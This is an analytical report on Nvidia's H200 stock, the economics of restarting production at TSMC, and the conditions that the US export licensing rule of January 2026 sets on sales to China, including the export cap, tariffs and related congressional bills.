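Nvidia's balance sheet for 25 January 2026 allows a partial check on the figure of 700,000 H200s in stock. At $3,480 per chip, their components would cost $2.4 billion. The full cost would be higher because it also includes boards, assembly, testing and freight. Nvidia's cost of revenue was 28.9% of its sales in the year to that date. If the same ratio held for an H200 priced at $27,000, each chip would cost Nvidia about $7,800, and the whole stock about $5.5 billion.

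| Assumed cost per H200 | Cost of 700,000 | Share of finished goods | Share of all inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,480 | $2.4 billion | 28% | 11% |
| $7,800 | $5.5 billion | 62% | 26% |

The reported stock fits within Nvidia's finished-goods inventory at either cost. The higher cost, though, would leave only $3.3 billion for all other finished products, less than three weeks' worth at Nvidia's average rate of sales that year. If the chips cost that much, some of them were probably still work in process.

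This check can rule out a stock of several million finished H200s, but it can't confirm 700,000, because Nvidia doesn't divide its inventory by chip. Nvidia could report the same balance sheet with no H200s in stock. The supply commitments can't confirm the figure either, since they cover current and future products together.

Later reports that roughly 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong in November 2026 also suggest that Nvidia had access to chips on this scale, although some of them may have come from new production. Overall, 700,000 is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be wrong by 100,000 or more.

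The February shipment did not go as planned. The US government granted a licence that month for what Nvidia called "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers, but when Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing from the programme and did not know whether China would allow any imports. A chip shortage is an unlikely explanation, because the reported stock was more than eight times the planned first batch.

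### How stock shrinks or loses value

While Nvidia waits for permission to sell chips to one country, it can sell them elsewhere. This is much easier with the H200, which it sells worldwide, than with the H20. If cloud companies were as short of capacity as Nvidia told investors, many would presumably have bought H200s at some price. Holding chips for China therefore means giving up sales elsewhere, and the stock available in December might be gone by May.

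As chips in stock age, their value falls more than their number. Nvidia introduces a new design every year and lists new products among the possible causes of excess inventory. Export controls slow this loss of value in China by keeping newer chips out. According to Reuters, Chinese buyers considered 1.5 million yuan an attractive price for a board of eight H200s. The much slower H20 board had cost 1.2 million, and grey-market sellers were asking more than 1.75 million for an H200 board.

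A company that has written down its chips may still be able to fill a licence quickly, because a write-down doesn't remove any chips from its stock. Accounting rules require Nvidia to value its inventory at its cost or at what it expects to get for it, whichever is lower. When the expected price falls below cost, Nvidia records the loss immediately but can still sell the chips later. If it does, the sale looks unusually profitable, because Nvidia has already counted much of the cost. The $180 million gain on the H20s arose this way.

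There is no public record of a comparable write-down for the H200. Nvidia recorded $1.6 billion of inventory provisions in the six months to July 2026, but it didn't link them to particular chips.

Nvidia can also rework stock for another market, most easily early in production. Before packaging, it can put a memory stack into any product that uses the same type. Packaging joins the memory and processor into what is in effect a single part. Finished chips are therefore the hardest stock to repurpose if a licence never comes, although they are also the quickest to deliver if one is granted.

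### Stock compared with licences and orders

BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China by 11 May 2026. Four AMD licences of 75,000 chips each accounted for 300,000 of these, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia.

| Quantity | Chips | Compared with a stock of 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First batch planned for February 2026 | 40,000–80,000 | 6–11% |
| Nvidia chips licensed by 11 May 2026 | 579,868 | 83% |
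| Chinese orders reported in December 2025 | more than 2 million | nearly three times as many |

On these figures, Nvidia could have filled all its licences from stock and had about 120,000 chips left, without TSMC starting any new wafers. If the licences covered only standalone H200s, the surplus would have been about 20,000.

The stock figure is more than four months older than the licence total, which weakens the comparison. To fill the licences from that stock, Nvidia would have needed to keep 83% of the chips for China during that time, or 97% of the standalone H200s. It may well have sold too many elsewhere to do that, but even if it had sold a third of the 700,000, the remaining 467,000 would have covered about 80% of the licensed quantity. In July, the head of BIS was still describing exports as minimal. A lack of chips could explain that only if nearly the whole stock had been unavailable.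 Foundry capacity was therefore almost certainly not the binding limit on deliveries under the licences approved by May.

Chinese companies ordered two million chips before either government had settled its policy, so some of the orders may have been speculative. If all the orders were real and both governments had allowed them, Nvidia's stock would have covered about a third, and TSMC would have had to make the rest.

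## Restarting production of an older chip

To make the H200s Nvidia didn't have in stock, TSMC would have had to expand production of a chip Nvidia was moving away from. The physical work takes a little over five months, but in July 2025 Jensen Huang said restarting the H20 would take nine months. Most of the difference is probably time spent waiting for capacity. Nvidia also risks the US or Chinese government closing the market before the chips are ready.

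### What a restart requires

TSMC doesn't keep machines free for a chip that nobody is ordering. After the United States halted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia cancelled its H20 orders and gave up its production slots, and TSMC assigned the lines to other chips, according to reports relayed by TrendForce. To restart production, Nvidia would have had to wait for new slots.

Technical knowledge was less of a problem. The H20 is a cut-down version of the Hopper design used in the H100 and H200, and Nvidia's shipments of those two chips rose in the quarter to July 2025, according to VectorShift. So TSMC presumably still had working recipes and masks (the patterned plates used to project a design onto the wafer). A chip that had been out of production for years would be harder to bring back.

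Restarting production of a Hopper chip requires packaging and memory as well as new wafers. Hopper chips need CoWoS-S packaging, so a free CoWoS-L slot doesn't directly help. They also need older memory, with HBM3 in the original H20 and HBM3E in the H200, while Rubin uses HBM4. Memory makers shift their factories towards the newest type, so a customer who returns for an older one may have to wait for a new batch.

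Final testing requires sockets and software for the particular chip, and time on testers that may be busy with newer products. The H200's eight-chip boards need their own circuit boards, cooling parts and switch chips. None of these is as scarce as memory, but a missing part can still delay completion of an accelerator.

Nvidia can sometimes skip the slowest step, fabrication, by using processors it already has. Its H20 stock in July 2025 included processors that still needed packaging, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won't Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*. With memory and a packaging slot, those chips could have been ready in about eight weeks.

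### A timeline from order to delivery

Based on Epoch AI's production times, a restart would take at least 23 weeks: 13 for wafer processing, two for testing and cutting the wafers, and eight for packaging, assembly and final testing. Boards and shipping might take another four weeks, although nobody has published a figure for the H200's route through an American laboratory. The first chips would reach the customer after 27 weeks, or just over six months.

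Nine months is 39 weeks, which leaves 12 weeks for waiting. The table compares a restart that begins immediately with one that begins after a 12-week wait.

| Month after order | If capacity is free | If capacity takes 12 weeks to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSMC starts the wafers | Waiting |
| 2 | Wafer processing | Waiting |
| 3 | Wafer processing ends | TSMC starts the wafers late in the month |
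| 4 | Testing and cutting, then packaging | Wafer processing |
| 5 | Packaging and assembly | Wafer processing |
| 6 | Final testing, boards and shipping | Wafer processing ends |
| 7 | First deliveries | Testing and cutting, then packaging |
| 8 | | Packaging and assembly |
| 9 | | Final testing, boards, shipping and first deliveries |

Huang's estimate is therefore plausible for a company that has given up its place in the queue. He didn't break it down, and he may have meant the time needed to reach full volume. He also had reason to be cautious, since customers who expect a long wait are more likely to order early.

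Memory alone can cause the same delay. The stacks have to be ready when packaging starts, about 15 weeks after TSMC begins the wafers. If a memory maker needs 27 weeks to produce them, the first chips will be 12 weeks late even if TSMC starts on the day of the order.

### The H20 order of July 2025

Nvidia was reluctant to restart H20 production at first. According to *Nvidia GPUs Made for China Was Key US Bargaining Chip*, it told Chinese customers that stocks were limited and that it had no immediate plans to make more wafers. Huang said the decision would depend on orders. Supply chain sources cited by TrendForce on 21 July thought the stock would cover short-term demand and saw no sign of new orders to suppliers.

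Within days Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, two sources told Reuters. One of them said that strong Chinese demand had changed Nvidia's mind about relying on its stock, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) notes that the order would have added to the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s Nvidia reportedly already had. The total would have roughly equalled the number of H20s Nvidia sold in 2024.

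Nvidia placed the order before it had a licence to export any of these chips. The US government had only given an assurance that licences would be granted. They were granted in August, but by then Chinese regulators had raised security concerns, and Nvidia sold perhaps 6,000 chips under the licences. The existing stock was about a hundred times larger, so the new order turned out to be unnecessary.

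It is unclear how many of the 300,000 chips TSMC made. On Huang's timetable, they would have arrived around the end of April 2026. At roughly $3,000 each, they would have cost about $900 million, and Nvidia would normally have had to record a loss if it couldn't sell them. But Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows no H20 charge in the quarter to April 2026 and an insignificant amount in the next one. Nvidia may have cancelled the order, switched it to other Hoppers, or booked the loss earlier, so the accounts don't show how many of the chips were made.

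Even if China had welcomed the H20, the chips would have arrived at a bad time, because from January 2026 the United States was willing to consider licences for the H200, which was much faster and reportedly cost only about a quarter more. Loosening export policy can also ruin a restart if it lets customers buy a better chip.

### The H200 restart of 2026

Nvidia's plan was much larger when it approached TSMC about the H200 in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nvidia would fill the first orders from stock and ship the remaining 1.3 million chips later in 2026. It said the new production would start in the second half of the year, whereas Reuters had reported the second quarter.

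A second-quarter start is more plausible. Wafers started on 1 July would have become finished accelerators around 9 December, too late for Nvidia to ship close to 1.3 million by the end of the year. Even an April start would have been tight. TSMC would have had to start the last wafers by about 25 June for Nvidia to deliver everything by 31 December.

That would have meant starting some 32,000 wafers in 12 weeks, or about 5% of the world's output in the 5-nanometre family over that period. Packaging would have been harder, because the H200s would have needed perhaps 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month for about three months, or around 15% of TSMC's likely mid-year capacity. Averaged over the whole year, the same order looks much easier to fill, because it takes less than 4% of packaging capacity.

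Nvidia's plans then changed twice in March.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia asks TSMC to make more H200s |
| 5 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that Nvidia has stopped making H200s for China |
| 17 March 2026 | Huang says Nvidia is restarting production |
| 20 August 2026 | The press reports a stock of about half a million H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hoppers to China |

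Reuters reported that, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited by the Financial Times, Nvidia had moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin. The move can't have been a simple swap, because the H200 uses a 4-nanometre process and Rubin a 3-nanometre one. TSMC may have converted some of its equipment, or Nvidia may have exchanged one set of reservations for another. Memory supply may also have been part of the change.

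Twelve days later, Huang told reporters that Nvidia now had licences for "many customers in China" and that its supply chain was "getting fired up", as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reported. Nvidia also had purchase orders by then but had not delivered any chips, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026).

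Huang didn't say which step was restarting. If TSMC began new wafers that day, the first chips would have been finished around 25 August. If the restart took nine months, as Huang had estimated for the H20, the first deliveries would have come in mid-December, a month after Nvidia announced that shipments had stopped.

The number of new H200s this restart produced is unknown. It should equal the final stock minus the initial stock, plus the chips Nvidia sold in between. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in December 2025, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) puts H200 shipments to China at less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, which means fewer than about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. The $2.4 billion of sales Reuters reported for the following quarter would be another 89,000 chips at that price.

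These figures imply about 20,000 new chips, plus however many Nvidia sold outside China. The estimate rises by 100,000 if the Hong Kong total leaves out the GH200s that were in the original stock. If the Hong Kong total includes chips that Nvidia had already sold, Nvidia may not have made any new ones. The figures are also consistent with several hundred thousand new chips if Nvidia sold many outside China.

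The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which relays a Financial Times report, described the August stock as intended mainly for China. A rise from 500,000 chips in August to 600,000 by November would be consistent with new chips arriving from the spring restart, but the difference could just as easily come from rounding or from the two reports counting different things.

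### Whether a restart is worth it

Suppose Nvidia can sell an H200 in China for $27,000 and its full cost is $7,800, the higher of the two estimates used earlier for Nvidia's stock. Nvidia earns $19,200 per chip if the buyer pays the 25% tariff for passing through the United States on top of the price, but only $12,450 if Nvidia pays the tariff on the full price.

At a 70% yield, one wafer gives about 41 H200s or 20.6 B300s, since each B300 needs two processors, each about the size of the H200's single processor. If Nvidia earns its company-wide gross margin of 75% on the B300, we can calculate the H200 price at which the two chips earn the same gross profit per wafer.

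| Who pays the tariff | Profit per H200 | Profit per wafer of H200s | B300 price that earns the same per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $19,200 | $790,000 | $51,000 |
| Nvidia | $12,450 | $510,000 | $33,000 |

If the B300 sells for more than the price in the last column, Nvidia earns more by using the wafer for B300s. The same comparison works fairly well for memory, because a B300 has about as much of it as two H200s.

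In August 2026 Nvidia described its Hopper shipments as "dilutive to corporate gross margins", which means their gross margin was below the company's overall 75%. Both cases in the table are consistent with this, with margins of 71% and 46%. But a low percentage margin doesn't by itself make the H200 a bad use of capacity. When wafers or memory are scarce, the profit per wafer or per unit of memory matters more.

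Rubin is a stronger competitor to the H200 for capacity. Nvidia expects a planned data-centre site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million of its accelerators per generation, worth $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per accelerator, including network equipment and ordinary processors. At a 72% margin, the profit per accelerator would be $72,000 to $96,000. Two H200s, which need about as much memory as one Rubin, would earn a profit of $25,000 to $38,000. Some of the Rubin profit comes from the other equipment, but the gap is wide enough to explain why Nvidia might have moved capacity in March.

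Next comes the risk that the chips will never reach the customer. Let p be the chance that both governments still allow the sale when the chips are ready, π the profit on a delivered H200, ℓ the loss on one that Nvidia can't deliver, and A the profit from the best other use of the same capacity. A restart is worthwhile if

pπ − (1 − p)ℓ > A,

or equivalently if p > (A + ℓ) / (π + ℓ).

The table gives the lowest acceptable chance of delivery. For the last column, I assumed a B300 price of $40,000, so the capacity for one H200 could earn $15,000 if used to make half a B300.

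| Tariff and unsold chips | Capacity would otherwise be idle | Capacity could make B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays the tariff, unsold chips are worthless | 29% | 84% |
| Buyer pays the tariff, Nvidia recovers half its cost | 17% | 82% |
| Nvidia pays the tariff, unsold chips are worthless | 39% | Never worthwhile |
| Nvidia pays the tariff, Nvidia recovers half its cost | 24% | Never worthwhile |

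If the capacity would otherwise be idle, even a rather unlikely sale can justify restarting H200 production. If the capacity could make Blackwells instead, Nvidia needs to be fairly confident of delivering the H200s, and in two of the cases even certain delivery wouldn't justify a restart. The resale value of unsold H200s makes little difference when capacity is scarce.

By August 2026 Nvidia was clearly in the second position. It expected revenue to grow by about 70% in its next financial year. It said customers wanted more than it could supply, and it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia also warned of "extreme pricing conditions in memory", so a newly made H200 would probably have cost more than one already in stock.

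Nvidia can commit to a restart in stages rather than as a single bet. The processor accounts for only about $425 of an H200's cost, and Nvidia can use the same one in an H100. The memory can go into other products until packaging begins. Nvidia could therefore start the wafers, wait about 15 weeks to see what the two governments do, and only then commit most of the money. This makes a restart less risky than the formula suggests, but Nvidia still gives up whatever else TSMC could have made with those wafers.

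### Who bears the loss

If a government closes the market, suppliers still expect payment for work they have done and for orders that Nvidia can't cancel. Such orders made up more than half of the $4.5 billion H20 charge. If 1.3 million H200s had gone unsold, Nvidia could have lost $4.5 billion counting only the cost of components, or about $10 billion at the full cost of $7,800 each. The H200 has customers worldwide, so sales to other countries would have reduced the loss.

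Prepayment shifts this risk to the buyer. Under the same assumptions, a non-refundable deposit of 29% of the price would cover Nvidia's full cost. It would also help Nvidia tell firm orders from speculative ones, because a company that only wants a place in the queue is less likely to pay for it. Chinese buyers may be better than Nvidia at judging what Beijing will do, so it makes some sense for them to carry that part of the risk. But they have no such advantage in judging what Washington will do, and a buyer who pays in advance could lose the money without receiving the chips.

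An export licence doesn't remove the risk for either side, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke it and Chinese customs needn't honour it. If each month brought a 5% chance that one of the governments would close the market, chips that take one month to deliver from stock would have a 95% chance of getting through, and chips that take nine months would have a 63% chance. A 63% chance is enough to justify using idle capacity in every case in the table, but not giving up Blackwells.

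Actual policy was more erratic than this. In the nine months after April 2025, the United States reversed its H20 policy and then moved to allow exports of the H200, while China turned against both chips. A company that began a nine-month restart at any point in that period would have delivered its chips under different rules from those in force when it ordered them.

A US government guarantee to compensate Nvidia for a revoked licence would make a restart safer, but it wouldn't help if Beijing refused the chips. A purchase commitment from Beijing would cover that risk but not the risk of a revoked licence. Without either, Nvidia has good reason to sell its existing stock first and order new wafers only after customers have paid.

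### When older production lines have room

The case for a restart is much stronger if newer chips can't use the capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes how accelerator designers are converging on TSMC's 3-nanometre processes. Nvidia is moving to them from the 4-nanometre process with Rubin, while Google is adopting them with its seventh-generation TPU and Amazon with Trainium3. As Blackwell production winds down, TSMC could have spare 4-nanometre capacity, which it could use to make H200s without taking wafers from newer accelerators.

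TSMC would also welcome the orders, because it has already paid for the factory and a discounted wafer earns more than an idle machine. Packaging can have slack too, as in mid-2025, when CoWoS-S inventory built up while CoWoS-L was still short.

In 2026, however, the 4-nanometre lines were still busy. TrendForce reported that Blackwell was driving strong demand for them even after TSMC had begun volume production of Rubin. It also relayed a separate report that Nvidia was shifting more of its wafer starts to Blackwell. Nvidia expected Vera Rubin to bring in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, with most of the rest presumably coming from Blackwell.

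TSMC can also convert some of the older equipment to 3-nanometre work, so a line with few orders may not stay idle for long. The capacity left for Hopper will depend on how fast Blackwell declines and how much equipment TSMC converts.

Spare wafer capacity wouldn't end the memory shortage. By the time TSMC has plenty of room to make the H200, the chip's memory may be the hardest part to get.

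## Supply conditions written into the US licensing rule

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 15 January 2026, Nvidia must satisfy the US government that exporting H200s to China won't reduce supply to American customers before it can ship them. The rule also sets a cap on exports tied to American sales of the same chip. Nvidia can meet these conditions fairly easily with chips already in stock. For orders as large as the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly placed, the cap would stop exports long before TSMC ran out of wafers.

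### Which chips and buyers qualify

Case-by-case review applies only to chips below the limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 GB/s). The H200 is well below both. AMD's MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 20,920, less than half a percent under the limit. BIS names both chips in the rule and evidently set the limits to include them. The limits restrict which products can go to China but not how many.

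The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip only for Chinese customers, as it did with the H20.

The buyer has to be in China or Macau, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. So if Chinese customs won't admit a company's H200s, the company can't use the same policy to install them in Malaysia instead.

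Paragraph (dd) of the rule lists what an exporter must certify or supply.

| Part of (dd)(1) | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (i) | The chip's specifications and the number shipped to users in the United States |
| (ii) | No delay to American orders, and no diversion of foundry capacity from American users |
| (iii) | Exports to China and Macau within 50% of US shipments |
| (iv) | No military, intelligence or weapons use |
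| (v)–(vii) | Checks on anyone who will use the chips remotely |
| (viii) | A description of physical security at the buyer's site |
| (ix) | Testing of every shipment by an independent American laboratory |

BIS can refuse an exporter who meets every condition. It can also approve one who hasn't yet shown any evidence, because paragraph (dd) lets the exporter commit to submitting the certificate before export instead of providing it up front. An approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked American supply.

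### Why the chips pass through the United States

BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, even if the chip and the buyer are the same. Nvidia therefore has to send H200s from Taiwan to the United States before exporting them to China.

Routing the chips through the United States lets the government have them tested and tax them. The testing laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and checks that TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips don't exceed the figures in the application. The rule sets neither a sample size nor a deadline, so a busy laboratory could delay deliveries. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory at any time,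 for any reason, and an exporter who relied on it would have to find another.

Trump imposed the 25% tariff on 14 January 2026, under a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the US. At the reported price of $27,000, the tariff is $6,750 per H200. If Nvidia delivered all 579,868 chips it had licences for by May 2026, the government would collect about $3.9 billion. The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October would have brought in up to $600 million.

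The tariff does not limit quantity. Even if Nvidia pays all of it, selling an H200 from stock remains very profitable, so the tariff mainly affects decisions about new production.

### What the 50% cap counts

The introduction to the BIS rule describes the cap by comparing the amount of "product" shipped to each country. The binding text in paragraph (dd)(1)(iii) instead limits the total TPP, a measure of computing power, that may be exported to half of the total TPP that American users have received.

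The two versions give the same answer, because the cap compares each chip only with itself. Every H200 of a given specification has the same TPP, so that number cancels out. If E is the number exported to China and Macau, and U is the number shipped to American users between the chip's launch and the licence application, then

E ≤ 0.5 × U.

Blackwell sales don't raise Nvidia's H200 cap, because BIS didn't count all of a company's chips together. If it had, each B300 sold in the United States would have allowed Nvidia to export 1.9 H200s, since a B300 has a TPP of about 60,000.

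The cap applies to total exports of the product, because paragraph (dd)(1)(iii) refers to the aggregate exported to China or Macau and does not limit it to a single licence. AMD has four licences for 75,000 chips each, so it needs 600,000 American shipments to export the full amount under all four. If the cap applied to each licence separately, 150,000 would be enough.

Server makers can also apply for licences, and the rule doesn't specify whether their exports count together with Nvidia's, although the word "aggregate" suggests that they do. The cap applies to exports, not to licence approvals, so BIS could approve licences totalling more than the cap and rely on exporters to stop before they exceed it.

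The cap is based on US shipments since a chip's launch, so it is a poor measure of current supply. A chip that sold well in the United States in 2024 has a large allowance in 2026, even if American buyers can no longer get it. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so it has few or no American sales to count. It is much slower than the H200, but its allowance is close to zero.

### Whether American sales are large enough

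The table shows how many chips American users must have received to support various quantities for China. The AMD row assumes that all of AMD's licences are for the MI325X.

| Chips for China | Quantity | US shipments required |
|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered by October 2026 (estimate) | about 120,000 | 240,000 |
| AMD chips licensed by 11 May 2026 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia chips licensed by 11 May 2026 | 579,868 | 1,159,736 |
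| H200 orders reported in December 2025 | 2 million | 4 million |

Neither company publishes its US shipments of these chips, but their revenue gives a rough idea. Nvidia told investors in November 2024 that quarterly H200 sales had reached double-digit billions of dollars. At $27,000 each, $10 billion is about 370,000 chips. If Nvidia sold as many in the following quarter, and if every Hopper it made in 2025 was an H200, the worldwide total would be 1.5 to 1.7 million by the end of 2025.

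American users would need to have received between two-thirds and three-quarters of those chips to support Nvidia's licences. The share would have to be higher because the 2025 figure includes H100s and probably several hundred thousand H20s. But "double-digit billions" could mean much more than ten. Nvidia's licences were probably close to the cap and may have exceeded it.

AMD's position looks much worse. All its AI accelerators together brought in a little over $5 billion worldwide in 2024. The MI325X only went on sale at the end of that year, and AMD launched its successor in June 2025. American customers would have paid $9 billion for 600,000 MI325Xs at an assumed price of $15,000 each, and $6 billion even at $10,000. AMD is very unlikely to have sold that many in the United States.

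How AMD got the licences is unclear. It may have promised to submit its certificates later, BIS may be applying the cap to each licence after all, or some of the licences may be for another chip. But if the rule means what it seems to mean, AMD can't deliver most of those 300,000 chips, however many TSMC is willing to make.

The cap probably didn't affect the H200s that reached Chinese buyers. To allow those sales, it required about 240,000 American shipments, fewer H200s than Nvidia sold worldwide in one good quarter of 2024.

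Larger exports would require more production, because each additional H200 for China requires two more for American users. If Nvidia's past US sales are just enough to cover the 579,868 licensed chips, then to export two million in total it would have to make another 1.42 million for China and sell another 2.84 million in the United States, or 4.26 million in all. These would need around 105,000 wafers, about 4% of the 2025 output of the 5-nanometre family. Their memory would cost $7.9 billion to $10.2 billion, or 23% to 29% of that year's world HBM supply.

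Even if Nvidia could get enough memory, it would need American customers for 2.84 million H200s, a chip from 2024. Most would rather have Blackwells or Rubins. Nvidia would have a reason to cut the price, since every two H200s it sells in the US allow it to export another at a profit of $12,450 to $19,200. But US demand for an ageing chip would probably limit how much of the two-million-chip order Nvidia could fill before foundry capacity did.

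### The promises about delays and diversion

Under paragraph (dd)(1)(ii), the exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if that would delay an American one. The promise covers all the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia has to consider orders for Blackwells and Rubins as well as H200s. It also covers orders that arrive after BIS grants the licence.

BIS allows exporters to take "normal lead times" into account, so the promise is less strict than it sounds for a company that can't keep up with demand. If everyone waits a year for a Blackwell, Nvidia can argue that a year is normal and that no order is late. The promise therefore does more to protect a customer's place in the queue than to limit the wait.

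The same paragraph forbids diverting "global foundry capacity that would otherwise be used" to make chips for American users. The ban covers any chips made with a similar or more advanced process, not just AI chips or the exporter's own products. Under a literal reading, Nvidia would break its promise if an H200 order used wafers that would otherwise have gone to Apple processors for American users' iPhones.

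The clause is much narrower about inputs. It mentions foundry capacity but not memory, which was probably the scarcest input in late 2026. TSMC's packaging might count as foundry capacity, but HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron almost certainly doesn't. If TSMC had wafers and packaging to spare, Nvidia could put memory intended for Blackwell chips into H200s and still truthfully certify that it had diverted no foundry capacity. The promise about delays would apply if this delayed an American order, but Nvidia might avoid delays by accepting fewer orders.

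Exporting a finished H200 from stock diverts no capacity unless Nvidia orders a replacement, because TSMC has already used the wafers. The diversion clause therefore did little to restrict the first sales to China. The clause became more important in March 2026, when Nvidia announced that it was restarting production.

### Does an exported chip displace an American one?

Critics of the H200 policy argue that when capacity is scarce, every chip for China means one fewer for an American buyer. Nvidia says licensed sales to China don't affect its ability to supply US customers. Either claim can be true of some chips, depending on where they come from.

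| Source of the exported H200 | What American buyers could lose |
|---|---|
| Stock that no American customer wants | Nothing |
| Stock that an American customer would have bought | One H200 |
| New production from spare wafers, packaging and memory | Nothing |
| New production from inputs that Blackwells need | Up to half a B300 |

The critics assume that factories are full, that the H200 and newer chips can use the same inputs, and that the displaced chips would have gone to Americans. The first assumption was broadly true in 2026. The second is true of memory and 4-nanometre wafers, but less true of packaging. The third is only partly true, because Nvidia also sells Blackwells in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. If American users would have received 60% of the displaced B300s, each new H200 would reduce their supply by at most 0.3 of a B300 on average.

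Counting chips understates the possible loss, because half a B300 has a TPP of about 30,000, nearly twice that of the H200 that replaces it. The gap is smaller for work that needs 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's argument is strongest for chips already in inventory. It is less convincing for new production, because the company reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin in March 2026. If capacity can be moved this way, H200 production had been using capacity that Rubin needed.

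A shortage of computing power at AI companies is weak evidence that exports displace American buyers, because a cloud company can rent out every H200 it owns while Nvidia still has some for sale. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* recounts that Nvidia drew this distinction after a remark about supply caused alarm. Unfilled American orders for H200s would be better evidence that exports from stock displace those buyers. For new production, it would help to know whether Nvidia cut or postponed wafers, packaging or memory for Blackwell chips when it ordered H200s.

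### What BIS can verify

BIS reserves the right to check certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", and exporters must provide supporting data. The cap is the easiest condition to audit, since BIS can compare invoices and shipping records with export data. But BIS must also establish where American customers installed the chips, because an H200 that an American company runs in Ireland doesn't count.

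The promise about delays is harder to check. BIS could compare the delivery dates Nvidia gave American customers with the dates the chips arrived. A run of late deliveries just after a large shipment to China would be suspicious, though a late component could also cause them.

Diversion is the hardest to verify, because it depends on what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. The best baseline would be the forecasts that Nvidia gave TSMC and its memory suppliers in November 2025, before Trump announced the H200 policy. If the planned number of Blackwells stayed the same after Nvidia ordered more H200s, the new H200s were probably additional. If the number fell, Nvidia would need to explain why.

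That baseline gets less useful with time. By late 2026 Nvidia had revised its plans for many other reasons, and a company that expects to sell to China can build those sales into its forecasts from the start. Nvidia also doesn't know what its competitors would have ordered, so it could sign the certificate in good faith and be wrong. The H200 uses the same type of packaging as Google's and AMD's accelerators, so an H200 order might displace one of theirs without changing Nvidia's own plans.

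BIS doesn't seem to have planned for much analysis. It estimated that the new policy would add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. This is based on a standard estimate for the application form, but working out what a foundry would otherwise have produced would take much longer.

The diversion clause may still deter the most blatant cases, such as cancelling an American company's Blackwells to make room for H200s for China, because emails and revised orders would leave evidence. For smaller or less direct effects, BIS mostly has to rely on what the exporter tells it.

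### Priority for American buyers

Congress had considered a more direct approach in 2025. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would require chipmakers to put American customers first. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the bill. Applicants for export licences would have to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", according to *"America First" for AI Chips* by the law firm Baker Botts.

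American companies would get a right of first refusal, a chance to buy the chips before they went to China or another listed country. An exporter would also have to fill its outstanding American orders and couldn't offer foreign customers better prices. If no American company wanted the chips, the export could go ahead.

A right of first refusal is easier to check than the diversion clause, because BIS would only need to know whether American companies had a fair chance to buy the chips and whether any accepted. But the right would do little for a company that wants Blackwells. If the company turned down an H200, the chip would go to China, even though its scarce memory could have gone into a Blackwell.

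Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that foreign customers would negotiate less seriously if an American company could take the chips at the last minute. Chipmakers would also have to give public notice of pending deals. The objection is reasonable for buyers with good alternatives. Chinese buyers have fewer, but the uncertainty would still give them and Beijing another reason to prefer domestic chips.

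CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objects that the act would also cover older chips that pose no threat to national security. Including them makes some sense as a way to protect supply, since an old design can use memory that a new one needs. The case is much weaker for chips already in a warehouse.

The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote is a poor measure of support for the act itself, because the act was in a package of amendments that senators considered uncontroversial. The House bill had no equivalent, and MeriTalk reported that negotiators left the act out of the final version.

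Banks was still promoting the act as a separate bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). BIS had already adopted a similar rule in January, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) credits the act with supplying that rule's core principles. The promise about American orders resembles the act's requirements, but BIS left out the right of first refusal, which would have let customers enforce their own priority.

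### A say for Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in individual licences. Senators introduced a version in May 2026, and Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, proposed one for the House defence bill in June (Mast 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

Under Mast's text, BIS would have to send Congress each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days for those submitted between 10 July and 7 September. Congress could block the export by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. If the president vetoed the resolution, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Successful blocks would probably be rare, but the notice period would delay every licence.

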